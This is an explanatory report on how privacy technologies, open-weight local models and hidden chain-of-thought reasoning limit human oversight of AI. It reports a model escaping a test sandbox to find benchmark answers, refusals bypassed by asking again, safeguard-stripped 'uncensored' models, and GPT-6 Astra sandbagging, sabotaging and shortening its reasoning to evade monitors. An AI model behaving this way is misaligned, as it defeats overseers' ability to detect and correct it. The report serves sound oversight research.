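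Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design rather than a product, distinguishes two uses of a TEE. It can hide users' prompts, and it can protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. The weights stay encrypted until a key server has checked the TEE's attestation and released the key. A developer can adopt either protection without the other, for example by protecting its weights from foreign spies while leaving prompts readable to the people who look for misuse. The company hosting the model may also decrypt prompts before passing them into the TEE, so customers and overseers can't tell who can read the prompts just from knowing that the model runs in one.

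Smaller companies can build sealed services too. Google Cloud offers developers a toolkit that lets an app encrypt prompts so that only an attested server can decrypt them.

### What overseers lose, and whether they have to

Hiding live prompts from the provider inevitably prevents its staff from reading them. The provider can still run a safety classifier inside the sealed area, but its staff see only what the sealed software lets out. An engineer reading transcripts may spot an agent deleting tests it was told to fix, even if nobody had thought of that failure, while a preset counter records only failures that someone anticipated. Evaluators can still run the same model on their own test prompts, but they won't learn how it behaves with real users.

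Statelessness, by contrast, is a choice. In September 2026 Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that would persist between sessions. According to Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), only users' devices would hold the keys. For each request the TEE would briefly decrypt the memory, use it, add anything new and encrypt it again. The service would remember a great deal about each user without Google seeing any of it.

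Such a memory could help detect misuse spread across sessions. In the earlier example, a monitor needed 29 weakly suspicious requests before misuse became more likely than not, and a stateless server keeps no record of past requests. Software inside the TEE could keep a running total in the user's encrypted memory without anyone reading the text. But Google presents the feature as a way to improve its assistants, not as a safety measure. Someone misusing the system could presumably reset the total by opening a new account.

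Under WhatsApp's approach, a sealed monitor can read only the current conversation, as with a classifier under zero data retention. The monitor also relies on the phone to send an accurate copy of the earlier turns. A modified app could leave out the incriminating parts if it passed WhatsApp's check that the app is genuine.

Relays and anonymous credentials are also optional. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design uses neither, and a TEE works with an ordinary login. When they are used, a classifier inside the TEE may recognise an obvious attempt to make a weapon and refuse to help, but the provider cannot tell which account to close. The provider can still limit how many credentials each device gets. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple also attaches eight bits of undisclosed information when it issues credentials, to help detect fraud. Eight bits allow 256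 values, which is enough to sort devices by risk but too few to identify a single iPhone.

A provider can keep users anonymous for some features and not for others. Some WhatsApp features select a server anonymously but then send requests to it directly, so Meta may see the user's internet address. This weakens protection against a dishonest operator, who might use the address to route a particular person's requests to a machine that someone has tampered with. Meta limits this risk by choosing servers at random and restricting retries.

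Losing the ability to watch one suspect more closely is harder to classify. Investigations normally start broad and then focus on particular people, which non-targetability prevents. If police obtain an order covering one iPhone user, Apple has no stored prompts from Private Cloud Compute to hand over and no way to direct that person's future requests to a server that records them. Apple could release software that records everyone, but people inspecting the public software log would see it.

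A company could write software that records only the people on a list, and publish it for researchers to inspect. In that narrow sense, the loss of oversight is a choice. But the TEE would need to identify each user, and anyone who gained control of the list could spy on whomever they liked. This would not be a small change, because a service that made it could no longer promise what Apple promises.

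 For any service that keeps the promise, the loss is effectively unavoidable.

Sealing the server does not hide what an agent does elsewhere. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, treat external tools and services as outside the protected boundary, or only partly within it. If a sealed agent attacks a company's website, the company can still see the attack in its own records, but neither the company nor the agent's provider can see the instructions behind it.

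### How far to trust the seal

A TEE shifts trust from the provider to other companies, starting with the chip maker. Anyone who stole AMD's signing keys could make an ordinary server look like a sealed one, and Meta considers its system unable to defend against collusion by its hardware suppliers. Even companies that design their own processors may need another company's. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips, to secure* reports that Google relied on AMD processors for its first confidential TPU, in November 2026.

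Researchers have also repeatedly bypassed the hardware protections of TEEs, as Meta acknowledged in its 2025 announcement of the WhatsApp system. That same year, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to defeat TEEs from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. These attacks required physical access to the machine. Side-channel attacks instead infer secrets from by-products of a computation, such as its timing, and AMD puts some of them outside the scope of its protection. The Nvidia GPU that Meta describes doesn't encrypt its own memory or the fast links between GPUs. Meta relies partly on those links being too fast for any equipment now on sale to intercept.

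The physical attacks are more serious than they first sound because the provider's own technicians, who are among the people the seal is supposed to shut out, already work inside the data centre. To counter such attacks, Apple photographs server components in high resolution before sealing each machine and fits a switch that detects tampering. Non-targetability also helps, since someone who breaks into one server gets requests from random users.

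Software can fail even if the chip is secure. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reported a flaw in the software that starts Private Cloud Compute servers. A researcher found it with Apple's public research tools, and Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. Public logs let researchers confirm that a server runs the published program, but that program is in machine code. To check that it matches source code they have read, researchers must be able to compile the source and get an identical file. At the end of 2025, neither Apple nor Meta made this fully possible. Trail of Bits rated the problem high severity at Meta because changing a single instruction could be enough to hide a back door.

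None of these weaknesses gives a legitimate overseer a reliable way to read the data. But because of them, a provider's claim that "not even we can read it" means only that reading it would be difficult, and how difficult depends on who is trying.

The privacy also takes extra computing power. Forough and colleagues still list the performance of GPU-based TEEs with large language models as an open problem, but the extra work caused by statelessness is easier to calculate. A chatbot normally saves its intermediate calculations so that it needn't process the whole conversation again at every turn. Meta switches off this saving between requests. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the model has to process n(n + 1)/2 turns' worth of text over a conversation of n turns, instead of n. For 20 turns, that is 210 instead of 20, although the work of writing the answers stays the same.

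### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate on data it can't decrypt, would remove the need to trust the chip.

A toy version shows how this is possible. The user chooses a secret odd number p, say 101. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the user adds a random multiple of p and a small even number:

c = pq + 2e + m

To decrypt, the user divides c by p and looks at the remainder, which is odd for 1 and even for 0. Suppose the user encrypts 1 twice, as 712 (7 × 101 + 4 + 1) and as 411 (4 × 101 + 6 + 1). The server, which doesn't know p, multiplies them and gets 292,632. Dividing that by 101 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the user correctly reads 1 × 1 = 1. Adding encrypted numbers works the same way, except that 1 + 1 comes out as 0, and a computer can build any calculation from these two operations.

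But the remainders grow with each multiplication. The two original numbers had remainders of 5 and 7, and their product has a remainder of 35. If the server then multiplies by 712, the remainder should be 175. But a remainder can't exceed 100, so it wraps round to 74, which is even, and the user reads 0 instead of 1. Practical schemes use enormous numbers and regularly refresh the encrypted data to shrink the remainders, known as "noise". This takes a lot of computation, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every word.

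Forough and colleagues put the slowdown from homomorphic encryption and related cryptographic methods at two to four orders of magnitude, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique too immature for AI inference, and it remains impractical for chatbots, whose users expect prompt replies.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, tried a compromise called Talaria. A TEE under the customer's control handles the readable data, while ordinary GPUs do the heavy multiplication by the model's weights. Before sending its data E to the GPUs, the TEE adds a random mask M. The GPUs multiply by the weights W and return

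(E + M)W = EW + MW

The TEE subtracts MW to get the exact result. In the researchers' tests, attacks that had recovered over 97.5% of the words from unmasked data recovered an average of 1.34% from masked data.

The masks have a weakness, at least as the paper's main equations define them. To subtract MW without knowing W, the TEE builds every mask from a fixed set of m patterns that the GPU operator also knows. Because m is smaller than d, the number of dimensions in the data, the operator can see the data unmasked in the d − m directions that the patterns don't cover. Using more patterns could mask those directions too, but it would also give the TEE more information about the weights, which the provider wants to keep secret. The attacks in the tests may not have exploited this weakness.

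Fully homomorphic encryption would blind overseers more completely than a TEE does. Software in a TEE reads the prompt, so it can refuse a request or, if its designers allow it, raise an alert. A server working on encrypted data could also run a classifier, but the verdict would be encrypted with the user's key. The server could multiply the encrypted answer by that verdict, so that a user who made a forbidden request would decrypt a blank, but the provider could not tell which requests had been refused.

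## Models that run on the user's own hardware

A person who runs a model on their own computer doesn't need sealed servers or homomorphic encryption, because the prompt never goes to a provider. "Local AI" can mean the assistant that comes with a phone, which the phone's maker still controls. It can also mean an open-weight model that nobody outside controls, because the user downloads it and runs it in software of their own choosing.

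### Assistants from the phone maker

Apple and Google build small language models into their phones for jobs such as summarising messages and suggesting replies. Prompts and answers stay on the phone unless the assistant passes a hard request to a server or the user agrees to share usage data. The vendor chooses the model, writes the filters around it, and can change both with a software update. Users can turn the assistant off, but they can't remove its filters without breaking the phone's security, which most people are unable or unwilling to do.

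The vendor can therefore still prevent some misuse, but it can't detect misuse. If its testers find a prompt that gets past the filter, the vendor can fix the filter on every phone that installs the update, but it won't find out who has already used the prompt. The phone can show a suicidal teenager a helpline number, but the vendor can't contact the parents, which OpenAI says it will try to do. The vendor could program phones to report such conversations, but that would mean scanning people's devices.

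### Open-weight models

When someone downloads an open-weight model, the hosting site can record the download. After that, nothing has to leave the computer except any requests an agent sends to websites.

A company that hosts its model can put classifiers around it, ban abusers, and withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. They can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals depend on parameters that the user now holds and can edit. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis that puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese lab Z.ai, at about $1,200.

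Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that somebody had already removed the safeguards. Some models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

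### How capable they are

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best hosted one in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different years using an index with a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes better weights. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

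The lag is longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a study published on 16 October by the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have since come out, so the gap may have narrowed. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, as one would expect if developers tune their models to the public tests.

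But an attacker only needs a good enough model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's hacking skills too dangerous. Vonk reports that by late September, Anthropic's researchers had found that GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at hacking. It built complete exploits (working attacks) for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, which involved taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%.

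Long attacks are harder for open-weight models. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. The agencies concluded, according to TechInformed, that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. AISI's simulated networks generally have no active defenders, so the results may overstate every model's abilities.

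### The hardware they need

Most personal devices can't run models of this size. A model's parameters normally have to fit in fast memory while it works, and the space they need is easy to estimate:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often compress each parameter to 4 bits at some cost in accuracy. At that size, the parameters alone take up:

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Hardware that can hold it |
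|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's phone model, as of 2025 | About 3 billion | 1.5 GB | A recent phone |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 10 GB | A gaming PC's graphics card |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | At least 18 H100s |

In August 2025, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (quoted in Willison 2025), one of the two OpenAI models was the most intelligent that a consumer graphics card could run, and the other was the most intelligent that a single H100 could run. Moonshot AI explains that Kimi K3 divides much of its network into 896 "experts" and activates only 16 at a time. This saves a lot of calculation but little memory, because the next word may need a different 16. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so it needs similar hardware.

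Running the best open-weight models "locally" therefore usually means using a company's server room or renting chips in a data centre. A gaming PC can only run models less than 1% of Kimi's size, but small models improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. If that has held, a gaming PC can now do roughly what the best hosted models could do in late 2025. One of those, Claude Opus 4.5, got about a third of the way through AISI's 32-step simulated attack. However, Epoch's finding concerned general performance and may not apply to hacking.

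### Misuse without provider logs

Few publicly documented cases of misuse involve locally run models, partly because such cases are hard to discover. The provider of a hosted model can search its own records and publish what it finds. Misuse of a local model comes to light only when someone captures the malware, seizes the computer or is attacked, and even then investigators can rarely tell from an exploit which model wrote it.

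Investigators can read the prompts that malware contains, even when the model runs on the user's own hardware. In August 2025 the security firm ESET found ransomware, which it named PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts as it ran, and ESET could read the prompts in its code. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. A month earlier, Ukraine's computer emergency response team had reported real malware, LameHug, which arrived in phishing emails to officials. LameHug generated commands with Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, but it sent its requests through Hugging Face's servers, so the company could have logged them.

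The evidence from 2026 consists mostly of tests and warnings. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, and that even a leak of Mythos Preview would have been more or less fine. By 30 October, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it after "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software. Those disclosures don't show that attackers were using local models, since defenders who use AI to find bugs first would produce a similar wave. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack with a local model would probably look like any other attack.

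Misbehaviour by the model itself is also easier to miss. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to find a benchmark's answers online. If a copy did something similar on a private server, the owner might notice, but Moonshot would hear of it only if the owner or a victim reported it.

### Removing dangerous material from training

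If nobody can watch a model after its release, the developer can try to make it less dangerous beforehand. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro and published the effect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says the company noticed the model's hacking ability rising during training. It traced the rise to security content in its general data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both from the training of the open version and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

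It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the older K3. The new training without filtering therefore added about 57 percentage points, and filtering reduced that gain by about a sixth.

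Such a small reduction makes sense, because finding a security flaw requires much the same understanding of code as fixing one. Filtering may work better where dangerous knowledge is rarer and more self-contained. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from a small model's training data. The filtering did no visible harm to the model's other abilities, and the model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it the missing material. It could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, though, and an agent with a search engine can often find such information itself.

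Moonshot justifies the release by saying that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule slows the spread of dangerous skills but sets no upper limit on them, so if closed models keep getting better at hacking, open ones are allowed to follow.

### Other places to check

An operating system could block known dangerous models by their file fingerprints, much as it blocks malware. But removing a model's safeguards also changes its fingerprint. The system could instead run a classifier on the model's input and output text. It would first have to detect that a model was running, which can look like any other heavy calculation, and a determined user could install a different operating system. These checks would mostly catch people who weren't trying to hide, and the classifier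 would have to read everyone else's text as well.

Hosting sites can delete models. Hugging Face removed one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that plenty of others remained. Deletion makes casual downloading harder but doesn't remove copies people already have. An "uncensored" tag doesn't reliably indicate danger, because novelists and journalists use these models too, and a small one may contain little information worth restricting.

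Cloud companies have more leverage, at least while the largest models need a rack of expensive chips. They know who is paying and could ask for identification. But they don't normally inspect what customers' programs do, and a customer can rent a sealed server that prevents this. The bills might not attract attention either. AISI estimated that, at the developers' own prices, a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

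The remaining option is to detect the harm itself. A bank's fraud checks and a company's intrusion alarms work regardless of which model the attacker used, and they don't require anyone to read private prompts. But they react late, and the time available is shrinking. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Someone planning a biological attack might also set off no alarm until it was too late.

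AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The "Five Eyes" security agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) seem to be planning on the same basis. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets their June warning as an admission that nobody can now restrict these abilities to well-meaning users.

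### What people gain from local models

The security writer Micah Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, argues that people can't trust OpenAI or Anthropic with their data and don't need to. As an example, Lee uses an uncensored version of DeepSeek to research tools related to a leaked dataset about 41,000 employees of the US Department of Homeland Security. A journalist has good reason to keep such work away from a company that a court could order to hand it over, but someone who wanted to harass those employees might type much the same prompt. Lee ran the model on Maple, a hosted chatbot, which avoids buying hardware but means depending on a company again.

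Some users care more about independence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language too small to interest commercial developers. Vonk likes that nobody can take a local model away, reprice it or quietly change it. Researchers also benefit, since some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, requires access to a model's parameters.

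Many of these benefits come from small models, while the loss of oversight matters most with the largest. For example, a model that diagnoses cassava disease doesn't help anyone hack a bank. One could therefore reasonably welcome local AI in general and still be wary of releasing the strongest models. The main difficulty is that defenders want strong models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, and Moonshot argues that open access helps teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. Without open access to strong models, an organisation that can't send its code to an outside provider might have to defend it with a weaker model than the attacker's.

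Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can restrict a hosted model the same day it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. A developer who is unsure can still publish the weights later, which favours waiting when the possible harm is large. Governments have so far left the choice to developers. US policymakers debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for advanced AI leaves out open models.

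### Does monitoring drive misusers to local models?

One argument against strict monitoring is that it merely pushes misusers onto local models, where nobody can see them. There is no good measurement of this, because a proper test would compare misuse of hosted and local models before and after a provider tightened its rules, and nobody has the figures for local models.

The indirect evidence on whether monitoring drives criminals to models they run themselves is mixed. The criminals and spies in Anthropic's September threat report used Claude, although capable open-weight models were free to download. Presumably Claude was better or more convenient, and the criminals' stolen keys cost them nothing. But Anthropic can only find attackers who stayed, so its reports would look much the same whether few or many others had left. Its 30-day retention rule is the closest thing to an experiment,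 but the known reactions came from lawful customers such as Microsoft. Those reactions show that monitoring can put off legitimate users, but they are weak evidence of how criminals respond.

The effect of switching is easier to estimate. Suppose that monitoring stops everyone who goes on trying to misuse hosted models, that a fraction d of misusers switch to a local model, and that the local model is q times as effective. The harm that remains, as a share of the original, is

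d × q

On the Chrome test, GLM-5.3 produced 50 exploits and Mythos Preview produced 56, so q is about 0.89. If every misuser switched, monitoring would reduce harm by only 11%. If half did, it would reduce harm by 55%. On the second test, q is 0.67, and the reductions would be 33% and 67% respectively. Hosted models have improved since April, which lowers q and makes monitoring more worthwhile, but each new open-weight release raises q again.

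The fraction who switch probably varies widely between kinds of misuser. A professional group can spread the cost of $1,200 and some rented hardware over many victims, and every banned account gives it another reason to switch. Someone acting on impulse is more likely to use the chatbot already on their phone, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. As open-weight models improve, monitoring of hosted models will probably catch fewer professionals, and their victims' own defences will matter more. Relaxing the monitoring wouldn't make those professionals easier to catch, because the provider would see less of what they did if they returned, and they would have stronger models to work with.

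## Reasoning that is hidden from customers and evaluators

Running a model locally helps oversight in one way, because the person running it can read everything the model writes, including its reasoning before it answers. A user noted in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the open-weight gpt-oss models give full access to their reasoning. Customers of OpenAI's hosted models and Anthropic's models get at most a summary, often with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that they can store but not read.

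Zero retention and sealed servers keep text from the provider, whereas hidden reasoning is text that only the provider can read. Customers can't use it to find out why an agent deleted some files, nor can evaluators use it to check whether a model was really trying on a test.

### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it gives an answer or calls a tool. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to good final answers. In the purest version of this training, nobody grades the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, argued that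 the chain of thought can therefore contain things that training punishes in an answer, such as a plan to cheat.

They also had an architectural reason to expect important computation to appear there. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but it can't return to a lower layer unless the model writes a token and reads it back in. A model with L layers can therefore do about L steps of computation in a row before writing a token, and roughly n × L steps if it writes n tokens. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can do about 60,000 steps instead of 60. Reasoning that needs more than about L steps in a row has to pass through the text, which works as the model's memory.

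A person may not be able to follow a model's written reasoning, and the text may leave out something relevant. On easier tasks, the model may not need to write its reasoning down and may do so only out of habit. Korbak and colleagues expected monitoring to be least dependable in those cases, because further training could remove the habit.

### What customers get back

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy instead, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) from AWS, the Amazon cloud business that resells Claude. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking*, and Google's guides *Gemini thinking* and *Thought signatures* describe the current arrangements.

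| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable version | A summary, if the developer asks for one; the newest models may require the organisation to verify itself first | A summary by a different model; recent models leave it out unless the developer asks | A summary, if the developer asks for one |
| Encrypted copy | Comes by default when OpenAI isn't storing the conversation | Comes with each block of reasoning | Comes as a "thought signature", often attached to a tool call |
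| Sending it back | Lets the model continue its earlier reasoning | Compulsory while the model is using tools | Compulsory for tool calls in Gemini 3, which otherwise returns an error |

No setting on Anthropic's API returns the raw reasoning. Anthropic also sometimes withholds a passage for safety reasons and sends an unreadable "redacted" block instead. Customers still pay for all the hidden tokens, at the same rate as the answer.

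The encrypted copy can surprise people who think they have a full record. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent saves on the user's disk and finding a 600-character signature instead of the text of the reasoning. Anthropic holds the key, and McCanna understood that getting the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement.

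### Encrypted reasoning under zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) creates a practical problem for agents. An agent that stops to run a program has to pick up its reasoning when the result comes back, perhaps minutes later, but the provider has promised not to keep anything. The providers solve this by making the customer store the reasoning:

1. The model writes its reasoning and asks for a tool call.
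2. The provider encrypts the reasoning with its own key, sends the block to the customer along with the tool call, and keeps no copy.
3. The customer's software runs the tool and returns the result, the earlier conversation and the block.
4. The provider decrypts the block, and the model continues from where it stopped.

Google compares the block to a "save state" in a video game. OpenAI includes one by default for every customer with ZDR and for anyone who switches storage off for a single request.

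After an incident, the customer has the encrypted reasoning and the provider has the key, so neither can read the reasoning alone. Customer-held keys reverse this arrangement, with the provider storing data that only the customer can open.

Investigators can't get around this by replaying the conversation elsewhere. OpenAI drops a reasoning block if it comes from another organisation. With GPT-6.2 and later, it also drops a block if someone has edited the conversation before it. Anthropic can reject a request to its newest models after such an edit, and blocks from several of these models work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. An auditor with a separate account would learn nothing from a client's blocks. Asking the model for its internal reasoning may not work either, because several Claude models can refuse to repeat it in an answer.

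### Why providers hide it

Developers probably hide reasoning mainly to keep rivals from copying their models. OpenAI describes its rules for dropping blocks as a safeguard against distillation. A rival that trains on answers alone has to work out how the model reached them, but the reasoning would show it the steps.

Some of the text is also unsuitable for users, because a model may go through dangerous details before refusing. AWS's *Thinking encryption* suggests telling users that a passage "has been automatically encrypted for safety reasons". Speed is another reason, as Anthropic says that leaving out the summary lets the answer start sooner.

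For oversight, the most important reason to hide a model's reasoning is that embarrassing passages would otherwise end up in the news and in lawsuits, which would tempt the company to train the reasoning to look good. Korbak and colleagues feared that such training would stop the text from reflecting what the model was doing. Even indirect pressure might have this effect. If the people who rate answers also see the reasoning, their preferences about the reasoning can affect the reward. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show reasoning to users, but made no recommendation.

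Hiding reasoning from the public doesn't fully prevent the problem. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during some training. After investigating, it concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on how easily overseers could monitor the models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by an outside reviewer at Redwood Research, concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Outsiders learned of the mistake because OpenAI disclosed it, and customers reading summaries would have had little chance of noticing it.

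These are reasonable grounds for not publishing every chain of thought, but much weaker grounds for withholding them from a vetted evaluator, who can sign a contract against copying, is used to dangerous material, and does not have to publish the embarrassing passages.

### What a monitor gains from reading it

A monitor is usually another language model that reads a record of what an agent did and flags anything suspicious. Korbak and colleagues collected cases where this worked because misbehaving models wrote down their intentions, in phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". In one case, a model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to, while the payment record would show only the transfer.

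An overseer can measure how useful the text is in two ways. The cheaper one is to have a language model grade it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed scoring each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, combined the two scores into

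monitorability = √(legibility × coverage)

so that text which is perfectly clear but leaves out most of the argument, with scores of 4 and 1, gets only 2. They then tested what happens when a developer trains a model to reason more briefly, which saves money. They rewarded gpt-oss-120b for correct answers and penalised long ones. After 200 training steps, its average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of hard science questions, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics.

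Those drops are modest, and the score is limited because a judge can tell whether the written argument would lead to the answer, but not whether the model actually reached it that way.

The more direct method is to give monitors different parts of the record and measure recall, the share of misbehaviour each one catches. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or every message. In some of its tests, the prompt contained a cue, and the monitor had to work out the cue's influence on the answer. Recall was much lower for the monitor that did not see the reasoning. In several examples, the model's reasoning explicitly linked its answer to the cue, but the final answer omitted the link even though the prompt had asked for a brief explanation.

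Seeing the actions is enough for overseers when the actions themselves are harmful. If an agent deletes a backup, the command is in the log whatever the model's reasoning was. Seeing the reasoning helps more when the action looks innocent or the model takes no action. The clearest example is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or chose not to, so an evaluator who can't see the reasoning has to infer which it was from patterns across many tests.

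### GPT-6 Astra

Until mid-2026 the measurements were fairly encouraging. Earlier that year, OpenAI studied whether models can control their own reasoning and reported that the reasoning text was generally easy to interpret and monitor. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with its new model on 3 September, reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", as quoted by Gizmodo and others.

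OpenAI tested three kinds of monitor. One was given the prompts and the reasoning, one was given the prompts, outputs and tool calls, and a "full-context" monitor was given the reasoning as well as the actions. OpenAI uses the full-context monitor to watch Astra in real use. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, full-context monitoring was also significantly weaker for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

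*Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay that quotes the card at length, gives the most striking figure. It concerns controllability, meaning how often a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning while still doing the task. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the scores were:

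| Model | Reasoning successfully controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Claude models had previously scored well above OpenAI's on this measure, so OpenAI isn't the only company with the problem.

In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make the reasoning disproportionately shorter. When OpenAI instructed it to sabotage a coding task unnoticed, a monitor that saw only the reasoning often missed the sabotage, while close monitoring of the actions mostly caught it. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, was harder to catch. Astra could sandbag on instruction without alerting monitors built to detect it, and OpenAI concluded that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This matters a great deal to outside evaluators because they rely largely on test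 results.

Some results were better. When OpenAI gave Astra a hidden mathematics problem alongside its main task, the full-context monitor always detected the extra work. But the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which a real overseer wouldn't know to do. OpenAI sees no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning inside unrelated text, and stresses that its worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, but this finding deserves some caution because OpenAI's case for Astra's good behaviour depends partly on reading the same reasoning.

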